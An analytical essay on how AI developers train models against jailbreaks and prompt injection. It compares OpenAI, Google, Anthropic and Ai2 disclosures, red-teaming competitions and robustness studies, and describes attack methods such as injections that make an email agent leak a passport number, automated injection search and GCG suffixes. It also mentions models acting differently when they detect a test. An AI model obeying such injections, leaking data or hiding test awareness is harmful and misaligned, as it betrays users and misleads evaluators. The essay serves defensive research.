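OpenAI gives much less detail about how it trained its newest models. In the GPT-6 Astra system card, it attributes part of the model's jailbreak resistance to "new robustness safety training techniques" without describing them. It adds little about prompt injection except that the scaled-up GPT-Red training was meant to preserve the model's ability to finish legitimate tasks.

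OpenAI also had Astra work through many examples of how to apply its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, and in the process taught it to recognise and withstand prompt injections. This is closer to teaching by example than to training against an attacker, though both methods could use the same attacks.

OpenAI also trained Astra to refuse more readily when a user has been flagged as potentially high risk. Over-refusal usually affects all users, but this training can concentrate it on the few who are flagged. It also makes part of the model's robustness depend on the external system that flags users, so tests of the model alone won't fully measure that robustness.

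OpenAI believes that Astra's high refusal rates on jailbreak tests result from its robustness training. That is plausible, especially since the gains extended to attackers OpenAI had held out of training. But the company also changed the mix of pretraining data and the grading used in reinforcement learning, and the system card includes no results for a version of Astra trained without the adversarial part.

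### How Google trained Gemini 2.5 on attacks

Google DeepMind has described one production model's training more completely. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) explains how they built attacks, turned them into training data and used the data to develop Gemini 2.5. The paper uses "adversarial training" loosely to mean any method that trains on adversarial data.

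Their main scenario is an agent that can read a user's email and act on it. The user asks for a summary of unread messages, and one of the messages contains an instruction to send private information, such as a passport number, to the attacker. The attacker can't see the user's request or private data in advance, and so needs a single injection that works on many people:

$$x^*=\arg\max_{x}\;\mathbb{E}_{u,d}\big[A(M(u,d,x),\,d)\big].$$

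Here $u$ is the user's request, $d$ is the private data, $x$ is the injection, and $M(u,d,x)$ is what the model does. $A$ is 1 if the model makes the function call that leaks the data, and 0 otherwise. Google's attack programs approximate this by searching over made-up conversations. Google then measures how often the best injection works on conversations the search didn't use.

Google used three search methods to create prompt injections. TAP and Actor Critic write them in ordinary language, while Beam Search looks for effective strings of random tokens. Against a version of Gemini 2.0 with no defences against injection, TAP succeeded close to 100% of the time in nearly every setting. Creating a highly successful injection cost less than $10.

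Before changing the model, Shi and colleagues tried eight external defences. The most useful was a warning, placed after the untrusted text, that told the model not to expose private information. This warning then became part of the recipe for training data:

1. Google created varied conversations in which an agent uses tools such as email, documents and calendars, with different kinds of private data at stake.
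2. It ran the three search methods, then used their results to generate many thousands of further injections that fooled the model.
3. For each successful injection, it ran the model again with the warning in place and kept the answers in which the attack failed. A classifier that saw only the user's request and the model's answer then removed any answer that didn't seem to serve the request.

Google fine-tuned Gemini on the resulting pairs of attacked conversations and safe answers. In effect, this trained the model to respond without the warning as it had with it. Using the model's own answers also kept the training close to its normal style, which Google hoped would limit any loss of quality. Google also used reinforcement learning on the attacks, which doesn't need sample answers. Shi and colleagues don't describe the reward.

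### What happened under adaptive attack

Google allowed its attack programs to search again against the finished Gemini 2.5. The email tool had appeared in the adversarial training data and the calendar tool had not:

| Attack | Email: Gemini 2.0 | Email: Gemini 2.5 | Calendar: Gemini 2.0 | Calendar: Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
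| Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

Shi and colleagues summarise this as an average reduction of about 47%, by which they mean percentage points, since the average falls from about 89% to 42%. Much of the drop comes from Beam Search. For the two attacks written in ordinary language, the average falls only from about 91% to 62%, and TAP still worked nearly every time on the calendar tool. Each success rate is for a single injection across many conversations, so an attacker who could try several injections might succeed more often.

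With a new tool, the training worked very well against random strings, fairly well against Actor Critic, and hardly at all against TAP.

Gemini 2.5 looked much more robust in a test with old attacks. Google replayed 1,799 prompts containing injections that it had optimised against Gemini 2.0, using five tools absent from the adversarial training. The attacks' success rate fell from 92% on Gemini 2.0 to 18% on Gemini 2.5. Shi and colleagues write that this test alone would have led them to overestimate the new model's robustness. Much of what other developers publish about robustness also comes from attacks that can't adapt to the model under test.

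In the calendar scenario, the warning itself worked far better than fine-tuning on answers written under it, which reproduced very little of its effect. TAP succeeded 10.8% of the time against Gemini 2.0 with the warning, 94.6% against Gemini 2.5 without it, and 6.2% against Gemini 2.5 with it. The comparison somewhat favors the warning because its text forbids exactly what this attack tries to do. Google also notes that such a warning may be impractical in a real product, where a user may want the agent to share private information with someone they trust.

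These results don't isolate the effect of adversarial training, because Gemini 2.5 differs from Gemini 2.0 in many other ways. Some of those differences probably made it easier to attack. Google found that models that are better at following instructions can also be better at following an attacker's instructions, and it suspects that this limited the gains against TAP and Actor Critic. If so, adversarial training helped more than the table suggests, but measuring how much more would require a comparison with a version of Gemini 2.5 trained without it.

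Google's claim that adversarial training needn't make a model worse has the same gap. The adversarially trained Gemini 2.5 Flash matched other leading models on a public leaderboard based on people's preferences. This result rules out severe damage, but not the possibility that the model would have been slightly better without the training.

Google disclosed less about Gemini 3. According to VentureBeat, the model card describes it as Google's most secure model yet and reports safety improvements over earlier models. It doesn't give absolute attack success rates for different kinds of product or show how those rates rise with repeated attempts.

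### Anthropic's training on simulated web pages

Anthropic describes adversarial training most clearly in an announcement on how Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injection in a web browser. The company says it uses reinforcement learning to build this resistance into the model. Training exposes Claude to injections embedded in simulated web content and rewards it for identifying them and refusing to comply, including when the injected text is designed to look authoritative or urgent.

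Anthropic gives few other details. It trained a production model on attacks, but it doesn't say whether people or programs wrote them, or whether they changed as Claude learned to resist. The reward is also unclear. As Anthropic describes it, an agent could earn the reward by spotting the injection and then abandoning the user's task. He et al. and Wallace et al. both made task completion part of the reward to prevent this. Anthropic may well do the same, since an agent that stopped at every suspicious page would be of little use, but the announcement doesn't mention it.

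Anthropic also has an internal team that continually attacks its browser agent, because it finds that human researchers "consistently outperform automated systems at discovering creative attack vectors". OpenAI found that GPT-Red broke far more scenarios than people did, but its comparison did not test the discovery of new kinds of attack, which is what Anthropic is describing.

The newer system cards add little about training. The description of post-training in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 amounts to a statement that the company worked to make the model behave according to Claude's constitution. It doesn't name any adversarial component or mention whether the model still criticises and rewrites its own answers, as in the original Constitutional AI research.

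According to other parts of the card, Anthropic employs outside workers who help improve its models by choosing preferred answers, evaluating safety and carrying out adversarial tests, so some of their attacks may end up as training data. Anthropic also tested Opus 5 on 129 browser environments that were not used in its training. This wording suggests, but does not state, that the model trained on similar environments, which would be consistent with the Opus 4.5 announcement.

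Anthropic used Claude models to review summaries of about 1.5 million episodes from the final phase of reinforcement learning, drawn from thousands of environments. The review looked for signs that the model being trained was exploiting loopholes or behaving unexpectedly. Anthropic doesn't report what share of the episodes contained an attack.

### The safeguards around Claude

Anthropic explains its external safeguards in more detail than its training. In many of its products, probes scan tool results before Claude acts on them and flag text that resembles an injected instruction. Some products also offer an "auto mode", in which a classifier blocks potentially dangerous actions.

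Anthropic's safeguards against Claude helping with chemical and biological weapons include real-time classifiers, a bug bounty that pays outsiders for finding weaknesses, and procedures for responding quickly to new jailbreaks. This adversarial testing targets the system around the model, so it can make Claude safer to use without changing how the model itself would respond to the same attack.

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos, the company's most capable models, are the same underlying model. Fable is available to everyone and has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos. Any difference in how the two handle a dangerous request therefore comes from the safeguards and isn't evidence about adversarial training.

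Little information is available about how Anthropic trained that underlying model. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI about the earlier Mythos 5 and Fable 5, lists their training data and methods as undisclosed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, found no meaningful differences between the training summary in the newer version's system card and those in previous cards.

Anthropic's training summaries are too short to explain some of its own results. For example, in its browser tests without safeguards, Claude Sonnet 5 was far harder to hijack than the more capable Mythos 5. Sonnet 5 may have had more or better training against prompt injections, or the difference may have had another cause.

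### The disclosures compared

The table covers only OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, so it doesn't show what Meta or the developers of open-weight models such as Kimi, DeepSeek and Qwen have disclosed.

| Developer and model | Adversarial component | Document | Level of detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, ChatGPT in early 2023 | One chatbot attacks another, and successful attacks join the training data | Press report quoted by Willison | One paragraph; success rates not stated |
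| OpenAI, GPT-5-Mini-R (research model) | A frozen attacker tests its drafts on the current defender | Paper by Guo and colleagues | Method, grading and effect of removing tasks; training compute not stated |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.6 | GPT-Red's injections added to reinforcement learning | Paper and blog post by Wallace and colleagues | Attacker described at length; share of GPT-5.6's training not stated |
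| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Scaled-up GPT-Red approach, with further new techniques | System card | A few sentences; new techniques not stated |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 | Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on automated injections | Report by Shi and colleagues | Data described step by step; reward for reinforcement learning not stated |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.5 | Reinforcement learning on injections in simulated web content | Product announcement | Two sentences; source of the attacks not stated |
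| Anthropic, Claude Opus 5 | Not stated in the description of training | System card | Safeguards and test results described at length |
| Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.2 | Training summary much the same as in earlier cards, according to Mowshowitz | System card | Brief |

Developers that publish more about their results don't necessarily publish more about their training. VentureBeat compared what the developers of Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 had disclosed about prompt injection, and found that OpenAI gave benchmark scores for GPT-5.2 but no attack success rates by type of product or over repeated attempts. In the Opus 5 card, Anthropic reports both kinds of success rate, with and without safeguards, but says almost nothing about how it trained the model.

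Developers seldom say how much of their training is adversarial. Google generated many thousands of injections, and Wallace and colleagues describe GPT-Red's attacks as one of many kinds of task in GPT-5.6's training, but neither gives a proportion. Knowing the proportion would help to explain the results. If attacks were a tiny share of training, adding more might help a lot, but if they were already a large share, the remaining failures would be more worrying.

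Developers have published almost as little about compute. Wallace and colleagues compare the compute used to train the attacker, GPT-Red, with that used for a production model's reinforcement learning. The comparison leaves out the compute OpenAI used to train GPT-5.6 against GPT-Red's attacks. Google reports how many queries its attack programs needed, which measures the attacker's effort rather than the compute used for the defence.

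Descriptions of the reward range from complete to almost absent. Anyone can read the Python programs that grade IH-Challenge. Wallace and colleagues explain in words when GPT-Red and its defenders earn rewards. Google does not describe the reward for Gemini's reinforcement learning, and Anthropic gives a one-sentence outline. These details matter because a small change in the reward can make a robust assistant refuse too much, as Guo and colleagues found when they removed one group of tasks.

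The most informative missing result is a comparison of the same production model with and without its adversarial training. Google compares Gemini 2.5 with Gemini 2.0, and OpenAI and Anthropic also compare new models with their predecessors, but these models differ in more than their adversarial training. Training a large model twice would be very expensive. A cheaper option is to add the adversarial training to a finished model and measure the model before and after, as Guo and colleagues did. This would give only an estimate of what adversarial training contributes, because the effect might differ when developers mix the attacks into the main training run, as OpenAI did for GPT-5.6.

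## What can be established from outside the developers

If a developer publishes its data and code, outsiders can search the data to find out whether the model was trained on attacks. They can then retrain the model without those attacks to find out whether that training is why it resists them. If the developer publishes only the weights, outsiders can test the model thoroughly but cannot see the training data. With a closed model, they can only send queries and count how often attacks succeed.

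### What each part of WildJailbreak does

The most useful open evidence comes from Ai2, a non-profit research institute. Several of the self-play systems took prompts from its WildJailbreak collection, which contains 262,000 prompts with answers. To build it, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *WildTeaming at Scale*, searched logs of real chatbot conversations and found about 5,700 distinct jailbreak tactics. They then had language models rewrite plain requests using two to seven of these tactics at a time.

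The collection has 50,050 plain harmful requests and 82,728 disguised ones, all paired with refusals. It also has 50,050 plain harmless requests that sound dangerous and 78,706 harmless requests written to look like jailbreaks, all paired with ordinary answers. To measure what each part contributes, Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on general examples with the refusals removed, and added different parts of the collection:

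| Safety data added | Plain harmful requests that succeeded | WildJailbreak attacks that succeeded | Persona attacks that succeeded | Harmless lookalikes refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1% | 71.0% | 66.0% | 0.8% |
| Plain requests only | 1.9% | 57.5% | 43.7% | 1.2% |
| Disguised requests and harmless lookalikes only | 20.8% | 2.5% | 16.0% | 2.8% |
| Harmful requests only, plain and disguised | 5.7% | 0.2% | 36.7% | 54.4% |
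| All four parts | 3.1% | 1.7% | 14.0% | 1.6% |

Training on plain requests alone did little to stop WildJailbreak's attacks, while training on the disguised requests and their lookalikes stopped nearly all of them. The base model, general data and training method stayed the same, so this is very direct evidence for training on attacks. However, the test prompts came from the same generator as the training prompts. The persona attacks are a fairer test because they came from another source. Training on the full collection still reduced their success rate substantially, from 43.7% with plain requests alone to 14.0%.

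The model trained only on plain requests did best on them, so an outsider who tested only with plain requests would have picked it as the safest of the five models.

Without the harmless prompts, the model refused more than half of the harmless lookalikes, as expected. More surprisingly, persona attacks also succeeded more often (36.7% against 14.0%). A plausible reason is that a model trained only on harmful jailbreaks can learn to refuse their style, which doesn't help against attacks written in another style. When harmless prompts share that style, the model has to tell them apart by what the user is requesting.

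*Self-Guided Adaptive Safety Alignment* (2025) describes similar over-refusal in reasoning models trained on data derived from WildJailbreak. More examples made the models safer but eventually made them refuse too much, mostly on harmless prompts that resembled jailbreaks. An even split between harmful and harmless prompts worked best among mixtures of 240 preference pairs.

### Removing the safety data from Tulu 3

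Ai2 used WildJailbreak in Tulu 3, a complete public recipe for turning Meta's Llama 3.1 base models into chat models. According to *Tulu 3* (2024), the fine-tuning stage used 939,344 prompts, about 12% of them for safety and related refusals. That 12% included 50,000 prompts from WildJailbreak and 50,000 from WildGuardMix. *WildGuard* (2024) introduced WildGuardMix, which also mixes plain and adversarial prompts, to train the WildGuard judge.

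When Ai2 removed all of this safety data, the 8-billion-parameter model's average on six safety tests fell from 93.1 to 74.7, while most other skills stayed about the same. Because Ai2 removed plain and adversarial prompts together, the experiment doesn't show how much the adversarial ones contributed.

Two models can also get similar scores without having had similar safety training. The Tulu model that scored 74.7 had received no dedicated safety data, while Meta's own chat version of the same base model scored 75.2. Some refusals probably remained in Tulu's general data, much of which came from other companies' models.

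Later training can also reduce the safety gained from earlier training. The 8-billion-parameter model's safety average fell from 93.1 after fine-tuning to 87.2 after preference training and 85.5 after reinforcement learning, even though the preference data also included safety prompts. Even a complete list of the attacks in a model's training data therefore wouldn't predict how robust the finished model is.

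### Olmo and the value of open data

Tulu 3 starts from a base model whose pretraining data Meta has not released. Ai2's Olmo models are open from pretraining onward. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) lists the material released for the second generation, which includes the weights, all the training data, the code, the training logs and thousands of intermediate checkpoints.

The third generation of Olmo models shows how an outsider could misjudge a model's training from its behaviour. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that Olmo 3 Think 32B, a reasoning model, averaged 68.8 on Ai2's safety tests. Ai2 then continued the same reinforcement learning run, on the same data, from 750 steps to 2,300. The resulting model, Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, averaged 83.6. An outsider comparing only the two finished models would probably conclude that Ai2 had added safety data, when it had only trained the model for longer. Ai2's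 summary of the longer run discusses gains in mathematics, reasoning and instruction following but doesn't explain the safety gain. The data is public, so other researchers can look for an explanation in it.

Because Olmo 3's instruction data is public, *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) could remove every row derived from WildGuardMix and every reply that opened with a refusal, then train models on the rest together with its own safety data. With a closed model, outside researchers could not have learned that WildGuardMix was in the data.

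Open data also lets researchers check whether a test is too similar to the training data. Ai2 found and removed training examples that overlapped with its tests, 0.7% of WildJailbreak and 1.1% of WildGuardMix. Subtler overlap can remain. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) points out that WildJailbreak and WildGuardMix both draw on the same collection of real conversations, so training on one may help a little on the other. A jailbreak detector trained on WildGuardMix did modestly worse on 412 WildJailbreak prompts chosen to be as unlike its training data as possible.

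### Weights without the training data

Most open-weight models come without their safety training data. Jiang and colleagues noted in 2024 that developers of leading models withheld this data even when they released the weights.

Released weights still let anyone run the model without the developer's filters, fix its settings, attack it with gradients and repeat a test years later on exactly the same model. Two other groups tested the released Self-RedTeam model this way and found that it didn't show the published improvement against persona attacks.

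If the developer has also released the base model, researchers can compare it with the chat model. The difference reflects everything the developer did after pretraining, including ordinary fine-tuning, RLHF and any training on attacks, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of training on attacks. Comparing successive chat models has the same problem, as the two Olmo models show. Researchers can also add their own adversarial training to an open-weight model and measure the effect, as many of the studies in earlier sections did. This shows what the method can do, but not whether the developer used it.

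### Two public competitions

The largest public tests of closed models are two competitions run by Gray Swan, the company that later tested GPT-6 Astra. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) covers the first, which ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025 and allowed both direct attacks and indirect injections. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) covers the second, whose scenarios OpenAI later replayed with GPT-Red.

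| | Zou and colleagues | Dziemian and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Prize money | $171,800 | $40,000 |
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41, including 4 from a pilot |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | 271,588, without duplicates |
| Successful attacks | More than 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Scenarios in which the most robust model failed at least once | All | 13 of 37, leaving out the pilot |

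Some of the apparent rapid progress in the last row is probably real, but the second competition was harder for attackers in two ways. An attack counted only if the agent took a harmful action and gave the user no sign of it. In one scenario, an attack succeeded only if the agent marked an email about a contract deadline as read and left it out of its summary. Participants also made far fewer attempts per model, with about 12,000 against Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model, compared with an average of about 82,000 in the first competition.

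In the first competition, indirect injections had an average success rate of 27.1%, compared with 5.7% for direct attacks. These averages can't be shares of all attempts, because only 3.4% of attempts succeeded (62,000 of 1.8 million). Zou and colleagues also selected 4,700 successful attacks and replayed them against 19 models. One attack per scenario was enough to make a model break the rules in 20% to 60% of scenarios, depending on the model, and ten were enough in nearly all scenarios for most models.

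In the second competition, attack success rates ranged from 0.5% for Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attackers took control more often than this, because an attack also had to be hidden to count as a success. Gemini took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but only about half of those met the other criteria. Opus 4.5 took the harmful action in between 1% and 3% of attempts.

Dziemian and colleagues asked vendors to switch off their filters, so the results reflect the models more than the products around them. They also turned off extended reasoning in most models. Participants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause, which real attackers usually don't, but each attack had only one turn to work. Participants' skill also varied, and the 50 most active accounted for about 88% of the activity.

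One entrant's adversarial training was publicly documented. Researchers used preference optimization to train Meta's SecAlign 70B, an open-weight model, specifically to resist prompt injection. The open-weight models, including SecAlign, were still generally less robust than the Claude and GPT models. The competition didn't include the Llama model that SecAlign started from, so the results don't show how much the training helped. They do show that a model with well-documented adversarial training can still be easier to attack than models whose developers disclose very little.

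### Who paid and who decides what to publish

The companies whose models were tested helped pay for both competitions. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, sponsored the first with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It also coordinated the judging with its US counterpart. Automated judges made the first decision, and government experts could review appeals.

UK AISI and AI companies also sponsored the second competition. Anthropic proposed it and commented on the design and the paper, and its three models were the most robust. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have employees among the authors, while Google, whose model came last, has none. NIST, the US standards agency that houses the successor to the US institute, describes the paper as a joint effort with Gray Swan, UK AISI and several AI companies. The ranking could still be right, since participants saw randomised names instead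 of the models' real ones and a program checked most of the harmful actions. But companies that help design the scenarios can influence which weaknesses a competition tests.

The public received the test environments and 95 attacks on an open Qwen model, none of which worked on a closed model. Each participating company received the attacks on its own models and on the open-weight ones, and the UK and US institutes received everything. Withholding working attacks makes sense for security, but it stops other researchers from repeating the main results. Companies can also train on the attacks they receive. If one did, a later model's good score on those attacks would be weak evidence that it resists new ones, and outsiders couldn't tell whether the company had trained on them.

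Gray Swan launched a third and larger competition in October 2026. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports that Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and the AI company Reflection AI provided $300,000 in prizes. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that every model on the public platform now has guardrails. The competition's results will therefore reflect models and safeguards together, and won't be directly comparable with those of Dziemian and colleagues. Gray Swan also runs private tests for AI companies, sometimes on models without guardrails, but the participants sign nondisclosure agreements. The public is therefore least likely to see the tests that would reveal most about the models themselves.

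Developers publish some of Gray Swan's private results in their system cards. VentureBeat quotes figures from Anthropic's card for Opus 4.5. Gray Swan attacked the model with an automated system that learns from its failures, and Anthropic decided what went into the card. In coding tasks, the attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the rate would reach 38% after ten and 99% after a hundred, so some tasks were evidently much harder to attack than others. In computer-use tasks with extended reasoning, no attack succeeded even after 200 attempts. VentureBeat later gives the same 4.7% as Opus 4.5's result on the benchmark from the first competition, so it may have mislabelled one of the two tests.

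### Why a robust model doesn't reveal its training

Suppose an outsider finds that a closed model resists nearly every attack. Write $R$ for that result and $A$ for the possibility that the developer trained the model on attacks. How far the result should change the outsider's mind depends on how much likelier it is with such training than without:

$$\frac{P(A\mid R)}{P(\text{not }A\mid R)}=\frac{P(R\mid A)}{P(R\mid \text{not }A)}\times\frac{P(A)}{P(\text{not }A)}.$$

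If 90% of models with adversarial training would pass the test, and 80% of models without it would too, a pass that seems impressive raises the probability that a model had adversarial training only from 50% to 53%. These numbers are invented, but a model might pass for at least three reasons other than adversarial training.

A more capable model might be more robust simply because it is better at recognizing that it shouldn't follow instructions in an email. The competitions suggest that general ability explains only part of the differences in robustness. Zou and colleagues found that o3-mini and o4-mini, two OpenAI models of similar ability, differed substantially in robustness. In the second competition, the correlation between a model's score on hard science questions and its attack success rate was −0.31. With only 13 models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about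 −0.7 to +0.3, so the result doesn't rule out a strong effect of ability.

Dziemian and colleagues conclude that robustness depends more on a model's family and training recipe than on its raw ability. That seems right, since Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had similar science scores, but attacks succeeded against them 8.5% and 4.8% of the time, respectively. But a training recipe includes pretraining data, ordinary refusal training and much else besides training on attacks.

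Longer reasoning could also help, because it gives the model time to check an instruction against the user's request, but the evidence is mixed. Zou and colleagues found a marginal benefit for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and a negligible one for o3-mini. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed successful attacks, 30% worked on the reasoning version of Kimi K2 and 35% on the version without reasoning. The two versions are separate releases, so their training may differ too.

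External safeguards are the hardest explanation to rule out by querying a product. A filter may remove a prompt injection before the model reads it, or replace the model's answer afterward. An error message sometimes reveals the filter, but a developer can make the product's reply look just like a refusal from the model.

A tester could look for side effects of adversarial training, such as over-refusal. In the WildJailbreak experiments, models trained only on harmful prompts refused more than half of the harmless prompts that resembled them. A closed model that did the same might have had similar training, although an overcautious filter would produce the same pattern. A lack of over-refusal is even weaker evidence about a model's training, because adding harmless lookalikes to the training data reduced those refusals to 1.6%. Outsiders are therefore likely to find fewer traces of this training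 when developers do it well.

A model may also behave differently when it detects a test. VentureBeat reports that UK AISI measured this awareness at 12.7% for a preview version of Opus 4.5. If a model is more careful when it detects a test, outside results will overstate its robustness in ordinary use.

### When an attack suddenly stops working

A jailbreak that worked last week can fail today even if the model hasn't changed, though users often conclude that the developer has trained the model against it. A model's output is partly random, and Dziemian and colleagues found that successful attacks often failed when rerun on the same model. If an attack works half the time, a single failure is little evidence of a change, but five failures in a row would happen only about 3% of the time with an unchanged model.

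If the drop in attack success is real, the system has changed. The developer may have retrained the model, or it may have added a filter, rewritten the standing instructions, changed how long the model reasons or sent the request to a different model. VentureBeat reports that attacks on GPT-5 succeeded 89% of the time in early outside tests and less than 1% of the time within two weeks of patching. These figures don't show which change OpenAI made. A filter or new instructions would be a natural guess given the speed, but a short round of fine-tuning can also take less than two weeks.

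Trying variations of the attack reveals more. If the original wording fails but a paraphrase works, the developer has probably made a narrow fix, either with a filter or by training on that prompt. If a whole class of attacks stops working, the change is broader, though the cause could still be a good classifier rather than a change in the model. Searching for new attacks reveals even more. When Google replayed old prompt injections against Gemini 2.5, the model looked far more robust than it did against new attacks.

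Comparisons between model versions can also favour the newer one by accident. In the replay of 2,679 successful attacks from the second competition, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. But 344 of those attacks were in the collection because they had already worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro, while none were chosen because they had worked on Gemini 3 Pro. Even if all 344 worked again, about 37% of the others must also have worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Most of the improvement is therefore real, but the replay doesn't show what Google changed.

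A lower success rate in a public competition could partly reflect a weaker field of attackers. Fredrikson told Kahn that AI companies have made their models substantially more robust since 2024, but also that fewer people now have both the skill and the willingness to attack the best ones.

### Access that would settle the question

Outsiders mainly need records to find out whether a developer trained on attacks. A developer could publish the number of attack prompts in its training data, where they came from, what share of training they made up and how it graded the model's answers. It could keep the prompts private and let an outside auditor check the figures against the data. The auditor could also check whether the training data included attacks from the tests the developer cites.

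Finding out whether adversarial training made the model robust requires an experiment. An evaluator would need two versions of the model, one trained with the attacks and one without, and the ability to switch filters and extended reasoning on and off separately, which gives eight combinations. Running new adaptive attacks against each combination, with the same number of attempts, would show how much each component contributes and whether one makes another unnecessary. The evaluator should also test harmless prompts that resemble the attacks to measure over-refusal. If training two full versions costs too much, the evaluator could compare checkpoints from before and after a separate stage of adversarial training, though this would be a weaker test.

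Smaller disclosures would help with routine testing. A fixed, dated version of each model would let researchers repeat tests, and a public log of changes to filters and system prompts would help explain sudden drops in attack success rates. An interface for researchers could report whether the model or a filter stopped an attack. Gray Swan has persuaded vendors to switch off their filters for one competition, so at least some access of this kind is practical.

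The evaluator would also need the right to publish the results, whatever they were, under terms agreed before the test. The UK and US institutes already hold the full attack data from the second competition and could receive paired models under similar confidentiality. They could then publish the success rates without releasing the attacks or the weights.

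## How much robustness adversarial training adds and what it costs

Developers haven't published a comparison of a production model with an otherwise identical model trained without adversarial training, but researchers can make such pairs from open models. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) made pairs across a very wide range of model sizes by saving a copy of each model after every round of training.

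### The same models before and after training

Howe and colleagues adversarially trained models from two open families, Pythia and Qwen2.5, with between 7.6 million and 11.6 billion parameters. They turned each model into a classifier for a task such as recognising spam. The attacker used GCG, the gradient-guided search, to choose ten tokens to append to an input, and succeeded if the classifier's correct answer became wrong. Using classifiers removes the need for a judge model to decide whether an attack worked.

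Each training round added 200 new attacks on the current model to a pool, then trained the model on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and from ordinary data. On several tasks, the attack success rate fell from above 90% to below 20% within five rounds. Further rounds brought the rate below 5% for models of every size. Accuracy on ordinary inputs usually stayed the same or improved.

Increasing model size alone improved robustness much less reliably than adversarial training did. Before adversarial training, the GCG attack fooled the smallest Pythia model on almost every film review and the largest on fewer than 20%. But on spam detection, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million, and on a task that compared the lengths of two words, size made no difference.

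Larger models learned more from each attack and needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness, but each round took so much more compute that they used more overall.

*Risk Under Pressure* (2026) extends this kind of analysis to chat models and measures attacks by the compute they need. It compares Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters and finds that the benefit of size depends on the type of attack.

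### When both sides spend more

Attackers can also buy better results. In the experiments by Howe and colleagues, attack success rose smoothly with the attacker's compute, even against adversarially trained models. Let $D$ be the compute spent on adversarial training and $A$ the compute an attacker needs to reach a success rate of 2%. The trend lines for each model size have the form

$$A = c\,D^{s},$$

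with $s$ below 1 for every size studied. When the defender doubles $D$, the attacker has to multiply $A$ by only $2^s$ to keep the same success rate. If $s$ were 0.5, for example, 41% more compute would be enough.

The lines for larger models were higher, meaning that attacking them took more compute for the same amount of defence. If that trend continued, attacking a large enough model would eventually take more compute than defending it. This is a long extrapolation from classifiers to much larger chat models. Howe and colleagues also point out that producing training attacks with GCG takes a lot of compute, and that perturbing activations might help the defender.

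The slope measures how fast the attacker's compute grows relative to the developer's, not which of them uses more. A developer trains the model once, while the attacker in these experiments has to repeat the attack for every input. An attacker who plants one prompt injection where many agents will read it doesn't have to repeat that work.

### Attacks outside the training data

Training on GCG also protected the classifiers from BEAST, a weaker attack that builds its string one token at a time. Training on random tokens, a much weaker attack, did little to protect the larger models from GCG.

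The most informative test used the same attack method but moved the added tokens. When the attacker inserted them 90% of the way through the input instead of at the end, large models kept most of their robustness and small ones kept less. When the tokens came at the beginning, none of the models reliably resisted them. Howe and colleagues ran this prefix test only once per model because it took a lot of compute, but the failure at every size suggests that the training had taught the models to expect attacks in a specific part of the input.

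Chat models show a similar pattern. Training on WildJailbreak protected a model much better against attacks from the same generator than against persona attacks from another source. OpenAI's IH-Challenge training, added to a finished GPT-5-Mini, cut the success rate of paid human attackers by about two-thirds. This is probably the best single estimate for a model of near-production quality, because the attackers could revise their attempts. But it covers simple rules that a program can check, and provides little evidence about jailbreaks.

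### Longer reasoning as a defence

A reasoning model can also become more robust without further training by reasoning for longer before it answers. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested this at OpenAI on o1-preview and o1-mini. They varied only the amount of reasoning, so the comparison is better controlled than most comparisons between production models.

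In the simplest tests, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore a marked section of text that the attacker controlled. The attacker tried to make the model give a particular wrong answer, such as 42. In another test, the model answered a factual question from a web page that contained injected instructions. As the model reasoned more, the attack success rate fell in most of these tests and often approached zero. In some cases it rose at first, because the model needed some reasoning to follow the attacker's instruction.

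Longer reasoning didn't help as much with harmful requests. An attacker that kept revising its prompt often found a wording that didn't clearly break the policy, and more reasoning can't resolve an ambiguity in the policy itself. Zaremba and colleagues compare the model to a judge who applies a law more carefully with more time but can't repair a badly written one. They also found an attack that gets the model to reason less.

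"Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness" presents extra reasoning as a way around the main weakness of adversarial training, which is that the developer must know what kinds of change an attacker might make. Extra reasoning doesn't require this knowledge, and it usually improves ordinary answers too. The experiments used no adversarial training on the tested tasks, but the o1 models had already been through safety training, so the results don't show what reasoning would do for a model that had never learned to refuse or to rank instructions.

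*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) proposes that reasoning helps more when the parts of an attacked input resemble what the model saw in training, so models that are already robust, for example through adversarial training, gain the most. In its experiments, less robust models also benefited from reasoning when the attacker could make only smaller changes. If this is right, adversarial training and reasoning work better together than either does alone.

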